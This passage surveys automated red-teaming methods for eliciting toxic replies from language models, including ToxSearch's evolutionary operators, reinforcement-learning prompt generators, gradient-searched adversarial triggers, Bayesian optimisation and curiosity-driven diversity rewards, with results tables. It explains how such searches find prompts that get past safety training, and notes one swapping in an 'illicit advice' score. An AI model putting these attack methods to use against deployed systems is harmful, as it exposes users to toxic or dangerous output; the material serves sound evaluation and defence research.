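ToxSearch starts with 100 harmful questions and keeps many of their descendants. Shelar and Desell call it a (μ+λ) strategy, where μ is the number of prompts in the population and λ is the number of children in a generation. In early versions μ was fixed, but the population quickly converged on a single topic and the search failed to find toxic replies. So they let the population grow and sorted prompts by how their scores compared with the best score so far.

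If S is the best score, the thresholds are

elite: at least (1 − α/100) × S

removed: at most (β/100) × S

with α set to 30 and β to 3. When the best score is 0.60, a prompt needs 0.42 to count as an elite, and the search removes prompts that score 0.018 or less. A prompt at 0.25 is neither, so it stays in the population as a non-elite.

The thresholds move with the best score. If the best score is 0.30, the elite threshold is 0.21, so a prompt scoring 0.25 is an elite. When another prompt reaches 0.60, the first prompt is no longer an elite but can still become a parent. Shelar and Desell chose relative thresholds because near-copies of one successful prompt could fill a fixed number of elite places. Relative thresholds leave room for prompts on other topics, but near-copies can still make up most of the elites, so later versions of the tool sort prompts into groups.

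The original paper describes the search inconsistently. Its pseudocode selects the top 30 percent of prompts by rank, which differs from the threshold rule given here, and one passage says the researchers removed the non-elites, although the search needs them as parents. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes the thresholds as relative to the current maximum and includes non-elites in the original version's output, which supports the reading given here.

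In each generation ToxSearch chooses parents in one of three modes:

- By default, it picks one elite and one non-elite at random.
- If the best score has not improved over the last five generations, it explores, with one elite and two non-elites as parents.
- If the average score of recent generations is falling, it exploits what it has already found, with two elites and one non-elite.

To detect a decline, the program fits a straight line to the average scores of the last five generations and checks whether the slope is below −0.001. Each average includes the prompts the search is about to remove. Leaving them out would raise the average and could hide a decline.

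### Twelve ways to change a prompt

EvoTox changes a prompt in one way, by asking for a more provocative rewording. ToxSearch has twelve ways, called operators. Ten are mutations, which alter a single parent prompt, and two are crossovers, which combine two parents. ToxSearch applies every mutation to every parent and every crossover to every pair of parents, so two parents can have up to 22 children in a generation and three parents up to 36.

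Five of the mutations make small edits. One replaces a word with a synonym, and another with an antonym. A third hides a word and has the generator fill the gap with something that fits the context. A fourth, negation, reverses the meaning of the main verb or another key term. The fifth adds spelling and typing mistakes.

The other five mutations can change the whole prompt. Paraphrasing rewords it. Back-translation changes the wording by translating the prompt into Hindi and back into English. Shelar and Desell chose Hindi over French, Japanese, German and Chinese because it gave more varied results and the generator translated it back accurately. Style transfer changes a quality such as formality, politeness or length. Concept addition adds a harmful theme, such as discrimination or the exclusion of a group. Informed evolution, which Shelar and Desell adapted from EvoTox, shows the generator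 the ten highest-scoring prompts in the population with their scores and asks for a new one.

The semantic similarity crossover finds sentences with similar meanings in two prompts and joins them. The semantic fusion crossover uses the generator to merge the main ideas of two prompts into one prompt.

Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch ten times for 50 generations, with Llama 3.1 8B as both generator and target. They used Perspective API's general toxicity score as the fitness. The table gives averages over the ten runs. A child is invalid if the generator refused to write it, if it was not a question, or if it did not follow the instructions. The two elite columns give the percentage of children that became elites when they entered the population. The first is a percentage of all attempts, and the second excludes invalid children and duplicates.

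| Operator | Invalid (%) | Elite, all attempts (%) | Elite, valid new prompts (%) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym replacement | 4.79 | 6.29 | 6.76 | −0.06 |
| Synonym replacement | 12.59 | 5.89 | 6.95 | −0.06 |
| Negation | 18.38 | 4.45 | 5.67 | −0.07 |
| Filling in a hidden word | 27.95 | 5.55 | 8.34 | −0.06 |
| Typing mistakes | 53.62 | 3.02 | 6.41 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation | 20.08 | 4.35 | 5.52 | −0.08 |
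| Concept addition | 39.33 | 4.08 | 6.74 | −0.06 |
| Paraphrasing | 40.23 | 3.01 | 5.13 | −0.07 |
| Style transfer | 40.56 | 2.47 | 4.13 | −0.07 |
| Informed evolution | 43.98 | 8.28 | 14.95 | −0.18 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.00 | 1.99 | 8.69 | −0.06 |
| Semantic fusion | 55.68 | 2.06 | 4.60 | −0.06 |

### Why the search improves when the average child is worse

For every operator, the average child scored lower than its parent. No operator reliably makes prompts more provocative, so the search improves only by keeping the children that outscore their parents. The change in score varies widely between children. For synonym replacement, it averages −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 31 percent of the children would outscore their parents. With 20 or more children per generation, the search would usually have several improvements to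 choose from.

Part of the drop is probably an artefact of how ToxSearch scores prompts. It tests each prompt only once, and the target model's replies vary, so a prompt can become an elite partly because it happened to get an unusually toxic reply. An exact copy of that prompt would score lower on average. This would also help explain why operators as different as synonym replacement and semantic fusion show almost the same drop. Testing each parent several times would show how much of the drop remains.

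The −0.18 figure for informed evolution is not comparable with the others because it reflects a much harder standard. Shelar and Desell compared the child of an ordinary mutation with its parent, and the child of a crossover with the average score of its two parents. They compared the children of informed evolution with the highest-scoring of the ten prompts the generator had seen.

### Cheap edits and costly rewrites

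Shelar and Desell conclude that small edits and back-translation give the best results when compute is limited. Antonym replacement produced an invalid prompt in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, while paraphrasing, style transfer and concept addition failed about 40 percent of the time. They attribute many of the failures to the generator's safety training. A generator may well refuse to add a theme of discrimination to a question but still swap one word for its opposite. Corbo and colleagues' better results with an uncensored generator fit this explanation, and with such a generator the rewrites that often failed might take much less compute.

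The size of an edit doesn't fully explain how often it produces an invalid prompt. Adding typing mistakes changes a prompt only slightly, but more than half of the attempts were invalid, compared with only a fifth for back-translation, which rewrites the whole prompt. Semantic similarity produced no invalid prompts, but only about 23 percent of its attempts added anything to the population, and most of the rest were presumably duplicates.

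The results for informed evolution are the hardest to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which recommends using it sparingly because of its refusals and high variance. Informed evolution produced elites at the highest rate of any operator even when invalid attempts count against it, 8.28 percent compared with 6.29 percent for antonym replacement. Among valid new prompts its lead was larger, at 14.95 percent compared with 8.69 percent for semantic similarity, which the table ranks second although the paper's text says it did best. The table doesn't show high variance either, as the standard deviation was 0.11 for informed evolution and 0.12 or 0.13 for most other mutations.

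Invalid prompts may also be less wasteful than Shelar and Desell's account suggests. When the generator refuses, the search has used one call to it but doesn't need to query the target or the classifier. In EvoTox's timings, the target was usually the slowest part. Someone paying for each call to a commercial target model might therefore prefer informed evolution, which produced about twice as many elites per valid prompt as antonym replacement.

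Informed evolution builds on the ten best prompts, so it may keep producing similar ones, and Shelar and Desell warn that it could make overfitting worse. The differences in elite rates are uncertain. After correction for the number of tests, only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in the share of all attempts that became elites, and that pair did not include informed evolution. But 34 pairs differed in how often they produced invalid prompts, so the experiment shows quite clearly which operators waste attempts, though it doesn't settle which ones find the most toxic replies.

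### How far ToxSearch gets

The best prompt in those ten runs scored 0.60. In a later experiment with five runs, Shelar and Desell report a peak of about 0.47 for the original version of ToxSearch, with 95 percent of its prompts scoring below about 0.31. Most of what the search finds is therefore only mildly toxic by the classifier's standard, and the peak varies considerably between experiments. These figures can't be compared with EvoTox's plateau of 0.35, because EvoTox uses the highest of six scores and ToxSearch uses only the general toxicity score.

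ToxSearch also tests many more prompts than EvoTox. A run of 50 generations tests about 1,000, compared with 50 for EvoTox, though ToxSearch starts from 100 questions instead of one. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) timed runs of the same size with an extended version of ToxSearch. The median run took nearly 13 hours when the program made and tested prompts one after another, and about 4 hours when four processes shared the work.

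In the extended version, the search also multiplies a prompt's score by 0.85 if the target model refuses to answer. This penalty has little effect on a refusal that already scores close to zero. It matters more when a reply contains a stock refusal phrase but still gets a moderate score, because the prompt can then rank below one that drew a real answer.

The loop works with other fitness functions too. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replaced the toxicity score with the "illicit" score from OpenAI's moderation model, which is meant to detect advice on wrongdoing. After 2,000 evaluations, the 50 best prompts from the original algorithm averaged 0.60 in the median run. A small change in the program can therefore turn a search for rude replies into a search for dangerous ones, which is much closer to jailbreak testing.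 The result doesn't show that illicit advice is easier to obtain than insults, because the two classifiers' scales are not comparable.

Shelar and Desell describe their extended version of ToxSearch as a form of hill-climbing, in which prompts usually change gradually and different families of prompts take time to develop. They think their runs, which were limited to 1,000 evaluations, covered only the early and middle stages of the search. They compared the extended version with the original and with RainbowPlus, which can rewrite whole sentences at once. The three methods' peak scores did not differ significantly, but with only seven runs of each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

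## What other search methods are used, and what does each need?

An evolutionary search changes the prompts but leaves the prompt generator as it is. Other methods train the generator to write provocative questions from the start. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind developed this approach in 2022 in four steps, from plain sampling to reinforcement learning. Other researchers have used a target model's gradients to choose individual tokens, or a statistical model to predict which prompts in a large pool are worth testing.

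### From sampling to reinforcement learning

The target model was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. It was an ordinary language model with a hand-written text placed before each conversation to make it behave like a polite assistant. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026, which have had much more safety training. Gopher also wrote the questions.

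In the first method, zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The researchers cut each output off after the first question mark and kept sampling until they had the half a million questions described earlier. Of these, 3.7 percent drew offensive replies.

The second method, stochastic few-shot generation, puts five of the earlier questions into the list as examples before the generator writes a new one. The chance of choosing an earlier question x, with reply y, is proportional to

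e^(r(x, y)/T)

where r(x, y) is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, and T is a temperature, here 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose reply scored 0.1. The generator tends to imitate its examples, and the rate of offensive replies rose to 7.7 percent without any change to its weights.

For the third method, supervised learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 90 percent of the questions that had drawn offensive replies and kept the rest to check its progress. They went through the data only once so that the generator would not overfit and lose variety. Its questions then drew offensive replies 8.7 percent of the time.

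The fourth method, reinforcement learning, starts from this fine-tuned generator. The generator writes a question, the target replies, and the classifier's score determines the reward. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to make high-reward questions more likely.

### The reward and the penalty

The reward for a question is

−log(1 − r(x, y)).

The generator's reward is 0.7 when the classifier considers a reply 50 percent likely to be offensive, 2.3 at 90 percent, and 4.6 at 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds as much reward as going from 0 to 90, so the reward still rises substantially after a reply passes the 50 percent mark at which it counts as offensive. Text without a question mark gets a reward of −3, which keeps the generator writing questions.

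With this reward alone, the generator could settle on one successful question and repeat it forever. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of training. If q(w) is the starting model's probability for the next token w, and p(w) is the current generator's, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

summed over all tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model gives a word a probability of 0.01. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the penalty is about 0.004 if the generator raises that probability to 0.02, but 1.6 if it raises it to 0.5. The penalty also helps to keep the questions natural. The starting model writes ordinary English, so a generator that drifted into gibberish would have to choose tokens that the starting model finds very unlikely.

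Training minimises α times the penalty plus (1 − α) times the usual reinforcement learning loss, so a smaller α constrains the generator less. The table compares each method's results with those for questions written by paid human adversaries. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions share, so a higher score means less variety.

| Method | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU |
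|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 |
| Few-shot generation | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most presumably asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The generator succeeded 42.3 percent of the time, but mostly by finding the same weakness repeatedly. With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the human adversaries, and its questions were about as varied as theirs.

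Part of the increase came from the generator's questions becoming more offensive, since offensive questions tend to get offensive replies. But the rate also rose among inoffensive questions. About 3 percent of the zero-shot ones drew an offensive reply, compared with about 10 percent of those from a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may not always be worth the extra effort. When Perez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher to write the questions and lowered T to 0.001, few-shot generation alone drew offensive replies 13.4 percent of the time, close to the 13.9 percent for reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty. The few-shot questions were also more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but 36 percent of them were offensive themselves, about the same share as in the human set.

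Developers could use the replies to identify possible repairs. For example, the chatbot told one offensive joke that appeared 546 times in its training data, and developers could remove it from the data. Perez and colleagues also let the generator and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns. When the generator tried to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. A test of single questions can't detect this trend.

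### Why they trained their own classifier

Perez and colleagues found that Perspective API and similar classifiers judged the chatbot's replies poorly because they ignored the rest of the conversation. For example, "Yes, every one of them" is harmless when the question is whether someone enjoyed the biscuits but hateful when it is whether all members of some religion are liars, and a classifier that sees only the reply has to give it the same score in both cases.

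They therefore fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as the one the dataset's creators had trained on the same data (84.5 percent compared with 85.1), but had a higher F1 score (87.5 compared with 80.8). F1 combines the share of offensive texts a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

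Conversation history also biased the classifier. In the training data, the human adversary always spoke first, so texts in odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. The classifier learned this pattern and overrated the offensiveness of the generated questions, which also came first. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second turn, the share classed as offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. This change affected only their measurements of the questions, but it shows that a classifier can easily learn something other than offensiveness.

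### A smaller replication

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with models that anyone could download. GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, wrote the questions, and Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot answered them. A classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data judged the replies.

Srivastava and colleagues also changed the order of the steps. Perez and colleagues had fine-tuned their generator on successful zero-shot questions. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned one generator that way and another on successful few-shot questions, then trained each further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of offensive replies at each stage.

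| Stage | Zero-shot questions | Few-shot questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without training | 1.67 | 14.7 |
| After supervised learning | 3.71 | 42.05 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.15 | 68.91 |

Reinforcement learning added less than half a percentage point in the first column and almost 27 points in the second. A likely reason is that a generator that succeeds less than 4 percent of the time gets few large rewards, while one that succeeds 42 percent of the time gets many. The starting data can't fully explain the difference, because Perez and colleagues also started from zero-shot successes and reached 42.3 percent. However, their generator was far larger and already succeeded 8.7 percent of the time when reinforcement learning began.

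The few-shot questions were also biased. Many contained the same sexual word, and after reinforcement learning 83 percent of the questions did. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such a generator is of little use for finding racial prejudice or other kinds of failure. The 68.91 percent also doesn't show that the small generator was better than Gopher, because the target and the classifier were different.

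### Later work on trained generators

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, compared five versions of this method, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to the one version whose results they describe in detail. Removing both the penalty and LoRA, a technique that trains only a small number of added weights, made the results much worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both are necessary, but the first result suggests that LoRA can largely replace the penalty, perhaps because it also limits how far the generator can change. They used GPT-2 as both generator and target, so a larger model might behave differently.

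Some of the methods in their comparison keep prompts readable more directly, using a second classifier that detects gibberish. They train the generator to maximise toxicity while keeping the average gibberish score below a limit. The program raises the weight on gibberish when the generator exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Methods with such a limit generally balanced toxic replies and readable prompts better than methods with fixed weights.

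Readable prompts may still be ones that no user would send. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, reward the generator for text that the target model itself considers likely. For a conversation s, an addition a by the generator and a continuation s′ by the target, the reward is

α u(s′) + ζ u(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s)/length(a)

where u is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, and the Greek letters are adjustable weights. The second term covers additions and continuations that are harmless separately but unsafe together. The third is the target's average log-probability for each token of the addition, so an improbable text lowers the reward.

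The experiments began with ordinary Reddit conversations, from which the researchers had removed unsafe ones. Across four target models, the generator's additions led to unsafe text between 22 and 75.8 percent of the time. The targets had no safety training, so the generator did not have to get around refusals. Hardy and colleagues also found that training the generator only to elicit unsafe replies made its additions less probable, although more probable additions drew unsafe text more often. Without the third term, a generator apparently drifts away from natural text even when this is unnecessary.

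This method requires the target's token probabilities during training, which many commercial services don't provide. A tester can train the generator against an open model and then try it on a closed one, but the generator will have been optimised for the open model.

Other successors change what the generator learns from. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that a generator facing a fixed target and a fixed classifier will exploit a few rewarding patterns, as happened with "invisible". *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) replaces the fixed classifier with a language model that judges replies against a goal written in plain words. After training on many goals, the generator did better on goals it had never seen than the same model without the training. The paper's examples include writing malware and leaking data, so this is closer to jailbreak testing, but a goal could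 also describe a kind of insult.

### Searching token by token with gradients

Before language models were good enough to write their own test questions, researchers searched for provocative text one token at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for triggers, short sequences of tokens that produce a particular kind of output when placed in front of any input. They targeted the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁸ possible six-token sequences, too many to try.

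Gradients make the search manageable. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search starts with a meaningless trigger, such as one word repeated, and calculates a loss that is low when the model is likely to produce the desired text. The gradient of the loss shows how small changes in each embedding would affect it. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the expected change in the loss is approximately

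(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to e. The program can compute this for the entire vocabulary more cheaply than it can run the model once. It takes the most promising replacements at each position, checks their actual loss, keeps the best and repeats the process.

Wallace and colleagues used thirty racist statements they had written, rather than a toxicity classifier, to guide the search. They looked for a trigger that made these statements, on average, more likely, expecting GPT-2 to write similar statements rather than repeat them. Of the 100 samples they read that followed the six-token trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. One of the tokens refers to an ethnic group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. With a GPT-2 model about three times the size, the same trigger led to explicit racism in 58 percent of samples.

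The trigger itself is nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which builds on this work, attributes this to updating each token separately, and describes a later method that generates the whole trigger at once. The loss also doesn't measure fluency, so the search doesn't favor a sentence over a string of unrelated fragments. This limits what a tester can learn, because users are unlikely to type such a trigger by accident. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because these represent failures that users might meet.

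*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) removes the need for target statements by connecting the target model to a safety classifier and passing gradients back through both. A model normally picks one token at each step, and gradients can't pass through that choice, so the method uses the Gumbel softmax to replace it with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The classifier scores this mixture, and the program adjusts the prompt to lower the probability that the reply is safe.

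In the basic version, the classifier receives both the prompt and the reply. A variant judges only the reply, giving the classifier the word "Hi" in place of the real prompt. This presumably prevents the search from raising the score with an offensive prompt and a harmless reply, but it also removes the context that Perez and colleagues considered important. The tester needs gradients from both the classifier and the target, which rules out using a remote service like Perspective API as the classifier. Hardy and colleagues note that the prompts may be nonsensical even when the search includes a term for realism.

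### Bayesian optimisation over a pool of prompts

Bayesian optimisation is a technique for problems where the number of tests must be kept small. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a fixed pool of prompts, which may come from a dataset or a language model. The method first tests a random sample, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untested prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Similarity is measured between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of whole sentences.

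The program uses these predictions to choose what to test next. In the basic form of the technique, it chooses the prompt with the greatest expected improvement,

E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]

where f(x) is the unknown score of prompt x and f⁺ is the best score so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score is 0.35. One prompt has a predicted score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another a predicted score of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second has the lower prediction but about nine times the expected improvement, because it has a much better chance of scoring far above 0.35. After testing it, the program updates the Gaussian process and chooses again. Lee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for prompts that resemble earlier successes.

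A second version can create prompts outside the pool by replacing words in existing ones. It uses one Gaussian process to predict which prompts have the most promising edited versions and another to choose among the edits. A language model suggests words that fit the context, but the edited sentence may still read oddly.

The researchers tried several methods against BlenderBot with a limit of 20,000 tests, using a pool of a million questions written by the language model Bloom. Random choice drew offensive replies 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent for Bayesian optimisation without edits and 39.1 percent with edits. Supervised learning, in the style of Perez and colleagues, reached 12.0 percent, even though it had first collected replies to all million questions. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which had worked best for Perez and colleagues, so it doesn't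 show that Bayesian optimisation beats the strongest trained generator.

The success rate depends heavily on the pool of questions. With questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, random choice succeeded 25.2 percent of the time and the version with edits 65.2 percent. Lee and colleagues also tested an extended version that used the offensiveness of the prompts. Its success rate fell from 41.2 to 15.6 percent when they removed offensive questions from the Bloom pool and allowed only inoffensive edits. Much of the success on the full pool therefore depended on offensive questions.

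Choosing the most toxic prompts can work worse than choosing at random. In a test of GPT-3 with Perspective API as the classifier, the 10,000 most toxic prompts in the pool drew toxic replies 24.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent for random prompts and 50.6 percent for prompts chosen by Bayesian optimisation.

### The methods compared

The best method depends on the tester's compute and access to the target model, and on whether they want a reusable prompt generator or just a set of prompts. Training a generator takes a lot of compute, but it can then write new prompts indefinitely. Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search need fewer replies from the target and don't require training a language model, but they produce a limited set of prompts. Gradient search is practical only with the target's weights or a similar open model. The numbers in the table are what researchers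 used in particular experiments, not the minimum each method needs.

| Method | Access to the target | Replies needed from the target | Readability of prompts | What a tester can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | Replies only | 500,000 for Perez and colleagues | Ordinary questions | The list of successful questions |
| Few-shot sampling | Replies only | The same 500,000 to find examples, then one for each new question | Ordinary questions, more of them offensive | The successful questions, as examples |
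| Supervised learning | Replies only | The same 500,000 to find training data | Ordinary questions | A generator that writes new questions |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies only, but also token probabilities for Hardy and colleagues | One for each prompt written during training, besides any for the starting data | Usually fluent if a penalty or limit keeps it so, but often repetitive | A generator, though it may know only a few tricks |
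| Gradient search over tokens | Weights and gradients | Repeated passes through the model instead of ordinary queries | Usually nonsense | A trigger that works with many inputs and sometimes on related models |
| Bayesian optimisation | Replies only | 5,000 to 20,000 for Lee and colleagues | As readable as the pool, apart from awkward edits | The successful prompts; the predictions apply to one target |
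| Evolutionary search | Replies only | 50 per run for EvoTox, about 1,000 for ToxSearch | Mostly fluent, though ToxSearch sometimes adds misspellings | The archive or final population, as seeds for another search |

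## How can a search find many kinds of failure instead of one?

A search that only maximises a toxicity score isn't rewarded for finding a second weakness once it has found one that works, so it tends to produce many near-copies of one successful prompt. This problem is known as mode collapse. Perez and colleagues' questions about being invisible are an example.

Suppose a prompt generator has found two prompts whose replies score 0.95 and 0.94 on average. It earns most by always writing the better one, so training gradually removes the other, although a tester would want both. The KL penalty softens this effect. According to *Active Attacks*, the ideal generator under such a penalty writes a prompt x with a probability proportional to

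q(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where q(x) is the starting model's probability for the prompt, r(x) is the average score of the replies, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model finds the two prompts equally likely and β is 0.1, the better one is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.001, the value that Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used, it is about 22,000 times as likely. A larger β preserves variety, but it also keeps the generator close to a model that may be bad at provoking anyone. Hong and colleagues tried several weights, and none produced both varied prompts and highly toxic replies.

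A collapsed search is a poor test because ten thousand successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness. If the developer fixes that weakness, the success rate may fall to almost zero while every other weakness remains. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, since one model may do better only because it lacks that weakness.

### Coverage and two measures of diversity

Coverage is the share of a model's failures that a test finds. Nobody has a complete list of these failures, so testers can't calculate coverage directly. Instead, they usually measure how much the prompts that caused failures differ from one another.

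Perez and colleagues measured shared wording with Self-BLEU. A program checks how many of each prompt's short word sequences also appear in the other prompts, then averages the results. "Why are my neighbours so loud?" and "Why are my neighbours so rude?" share four of their five pairs of adjacent words, so they raise the score.

The other usual measure compares the prompts' sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The distance between two lists a and b is

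1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance over all pairs is the diversity of the set.

The two measures can disagree. "What makes the people next door so noisy?" shares no word pairs with the first question about neighbours, though it means nearly the same. Self-BLEU would count the two as different, while their embeddings would probably be close. If prompts repeat a fixed sentence with a new topic each time, Self-BLEU would count them as similar, while their embeddings would probably be further apart. Neither measure captures why the target model failed, so a hundred prompts may look varied and still exploit one weakness. A large set is also more likely to contain repeated phrases, so Hong and colleagues compared random subsets of 100 successful prompts.

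### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to pay the generator for novelty as well as toxicity. Their generator learns to maximise the average of

R(y) − β·KL − λ_E log π(x | z) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) + G(x)

where z is the text that the generator receives, x is the prompt it writes, y is the target's reply, and π(x | z) is the probability that the generator gave to the prompt. The terms work as follows:

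- R(y) is the toxicity classifier's score for the reply.
- KL is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- The logarithm is an entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts that the generator considered unlikely, which encourages it to write less predictably.
- B₁ is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU against every prompt written so far in training.
- B₂ does the same for meaning, using the similarity between sentence embeddings.
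- G(x) is a penalty for gibberish, which the researchers added when the target was a chatbot.

Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty terms depend on past prompts. A generator that picks at random from ten old prompts is unpredictable but finds nothing new. The novelty terms reduce the reward for those prompts each time they recur. Hong and colleagues gave each novelty term a weight of 1, the same as toxicity, and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01.

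The generator was the smallest version of GPT-2. In the first experiment, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 continued the text. The curious generator drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were more varied. It drew both more toxic replies and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning when tested against two models trained to follow instructions, one of them Dolly, with 7 billion parameters. Raising the sampling temperature increased variety much less than curiosity did. The entropy bonus alone did not reduce shared wording among the prompts, which supports the researchers' view that a search needs a memory of what it has tried.

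The example prompts for Dolly are less varied than the scores suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced almost the same question repeatedly. The curiosity-driven generator varied the wording, but five of its nine prompts printed in the paper are about sex. Some are unfinished sentences, which exploit Dolly's tendency to continue a text instead of answering it.

Hong and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with safety training. Its developers had reported that it gave no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts, but the curious generator found 196 prompts whose replies were classified as toxic. The four examples in the main text are polite. One reply, to a question about what a child can do for a parent, thanks the user and wrongly states that children can't provide any support. The classifier gave it an 85 percent probability of being toxic. Few people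 would call this reply rude, so the 196 prompts are weak evidence of toxicity.

In a pilot study, 16 people had five minutes each to provoke the same model. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5, and Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automatic testing is strong. But the generator had many more attempts. If it wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the earlier chatbot experiments, it succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

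### Toxicity as a threshold

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, object to maximising toxicity. A tester wants to know about every reply that crosses the toxicity threshold, and it hardly matters whether one scores 0.83 or 0.96. The score often measures the classifier's confidence, so people may find the lower-scoring reply worse. A generator that keeps pursuing slightly higher scores produces less varied prompts, for a gain that may be meaningless.

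DiveR-CT therefore maximises novelty on condition that the average toxicity score reaches a threshold, d. In simplified form, the reward is

novelty + λ(s(y) − d)

where s(y) is the toxicity score and λ is a weight that changes during training. When the average score falls below d, λ rises and toxicity becomes more valuable. When the average is above d, λ falls towards zero, and the generator gains more from novelty. The method treats gibberish in the same way, as a limit to respect. The condition applies to the average, so individual replies can still fall short.

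Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward. Hong and colleagues' version compares a prompt's meaning with that of every earlier prompt. After 10,000 prompts, one more copy of an unusual prompt barely changes its average similarity to the rest, so the generator can keep repeating it. DiveR-CT compares a prompt only with the 16 earlier prompts closest to it in meaning, so 16 copies are enough to remove the reward.

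The target in the main experiment was a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity method to roughly match DiveR-CT's success rates, because variety is easier to achieve when fewer prompts have to work. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety, and the score for variety in wording is based on Self-BLEU.

| Method | Success rate (%) | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning |
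|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity, high success | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity, medium success | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity, low success | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 |

Most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from rewarding novelty in any form. At high success rates, DiveR-CT produces prompts with clearly more varied wording, but its gain in the average distance between their meanings is only about as large as the variation between runs. Against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply because its fixed weights still favoured novelty when toxic replies became hard to get, whereas DiveR-CT could raise the weight on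 toxicity.

Zhao and colleagues also used the successful prompts to train the target model to refuse. Models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted attacks from three outside benchmarks better than models trained on the other methods' prompts. This result is better evidence of useful variety than a distance between embeddings, because the search did not use the benchmarks.

### A target that changes during the search

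*Active Attacks* trains the target to refuse successful prompts during the search, so that the generator is no longer rewarded for repeating them. In each round, the generator trains against the target, and the program saves the prompts that draw harmful replies. The program then has the target write refusals to those prompts and trains it to give them. Before the next round, it resets the generator to its starting weights so that the generator doesn't keep producing the same kinds of prompts. The default is five rounds, after which the measured variety stopped increasing.

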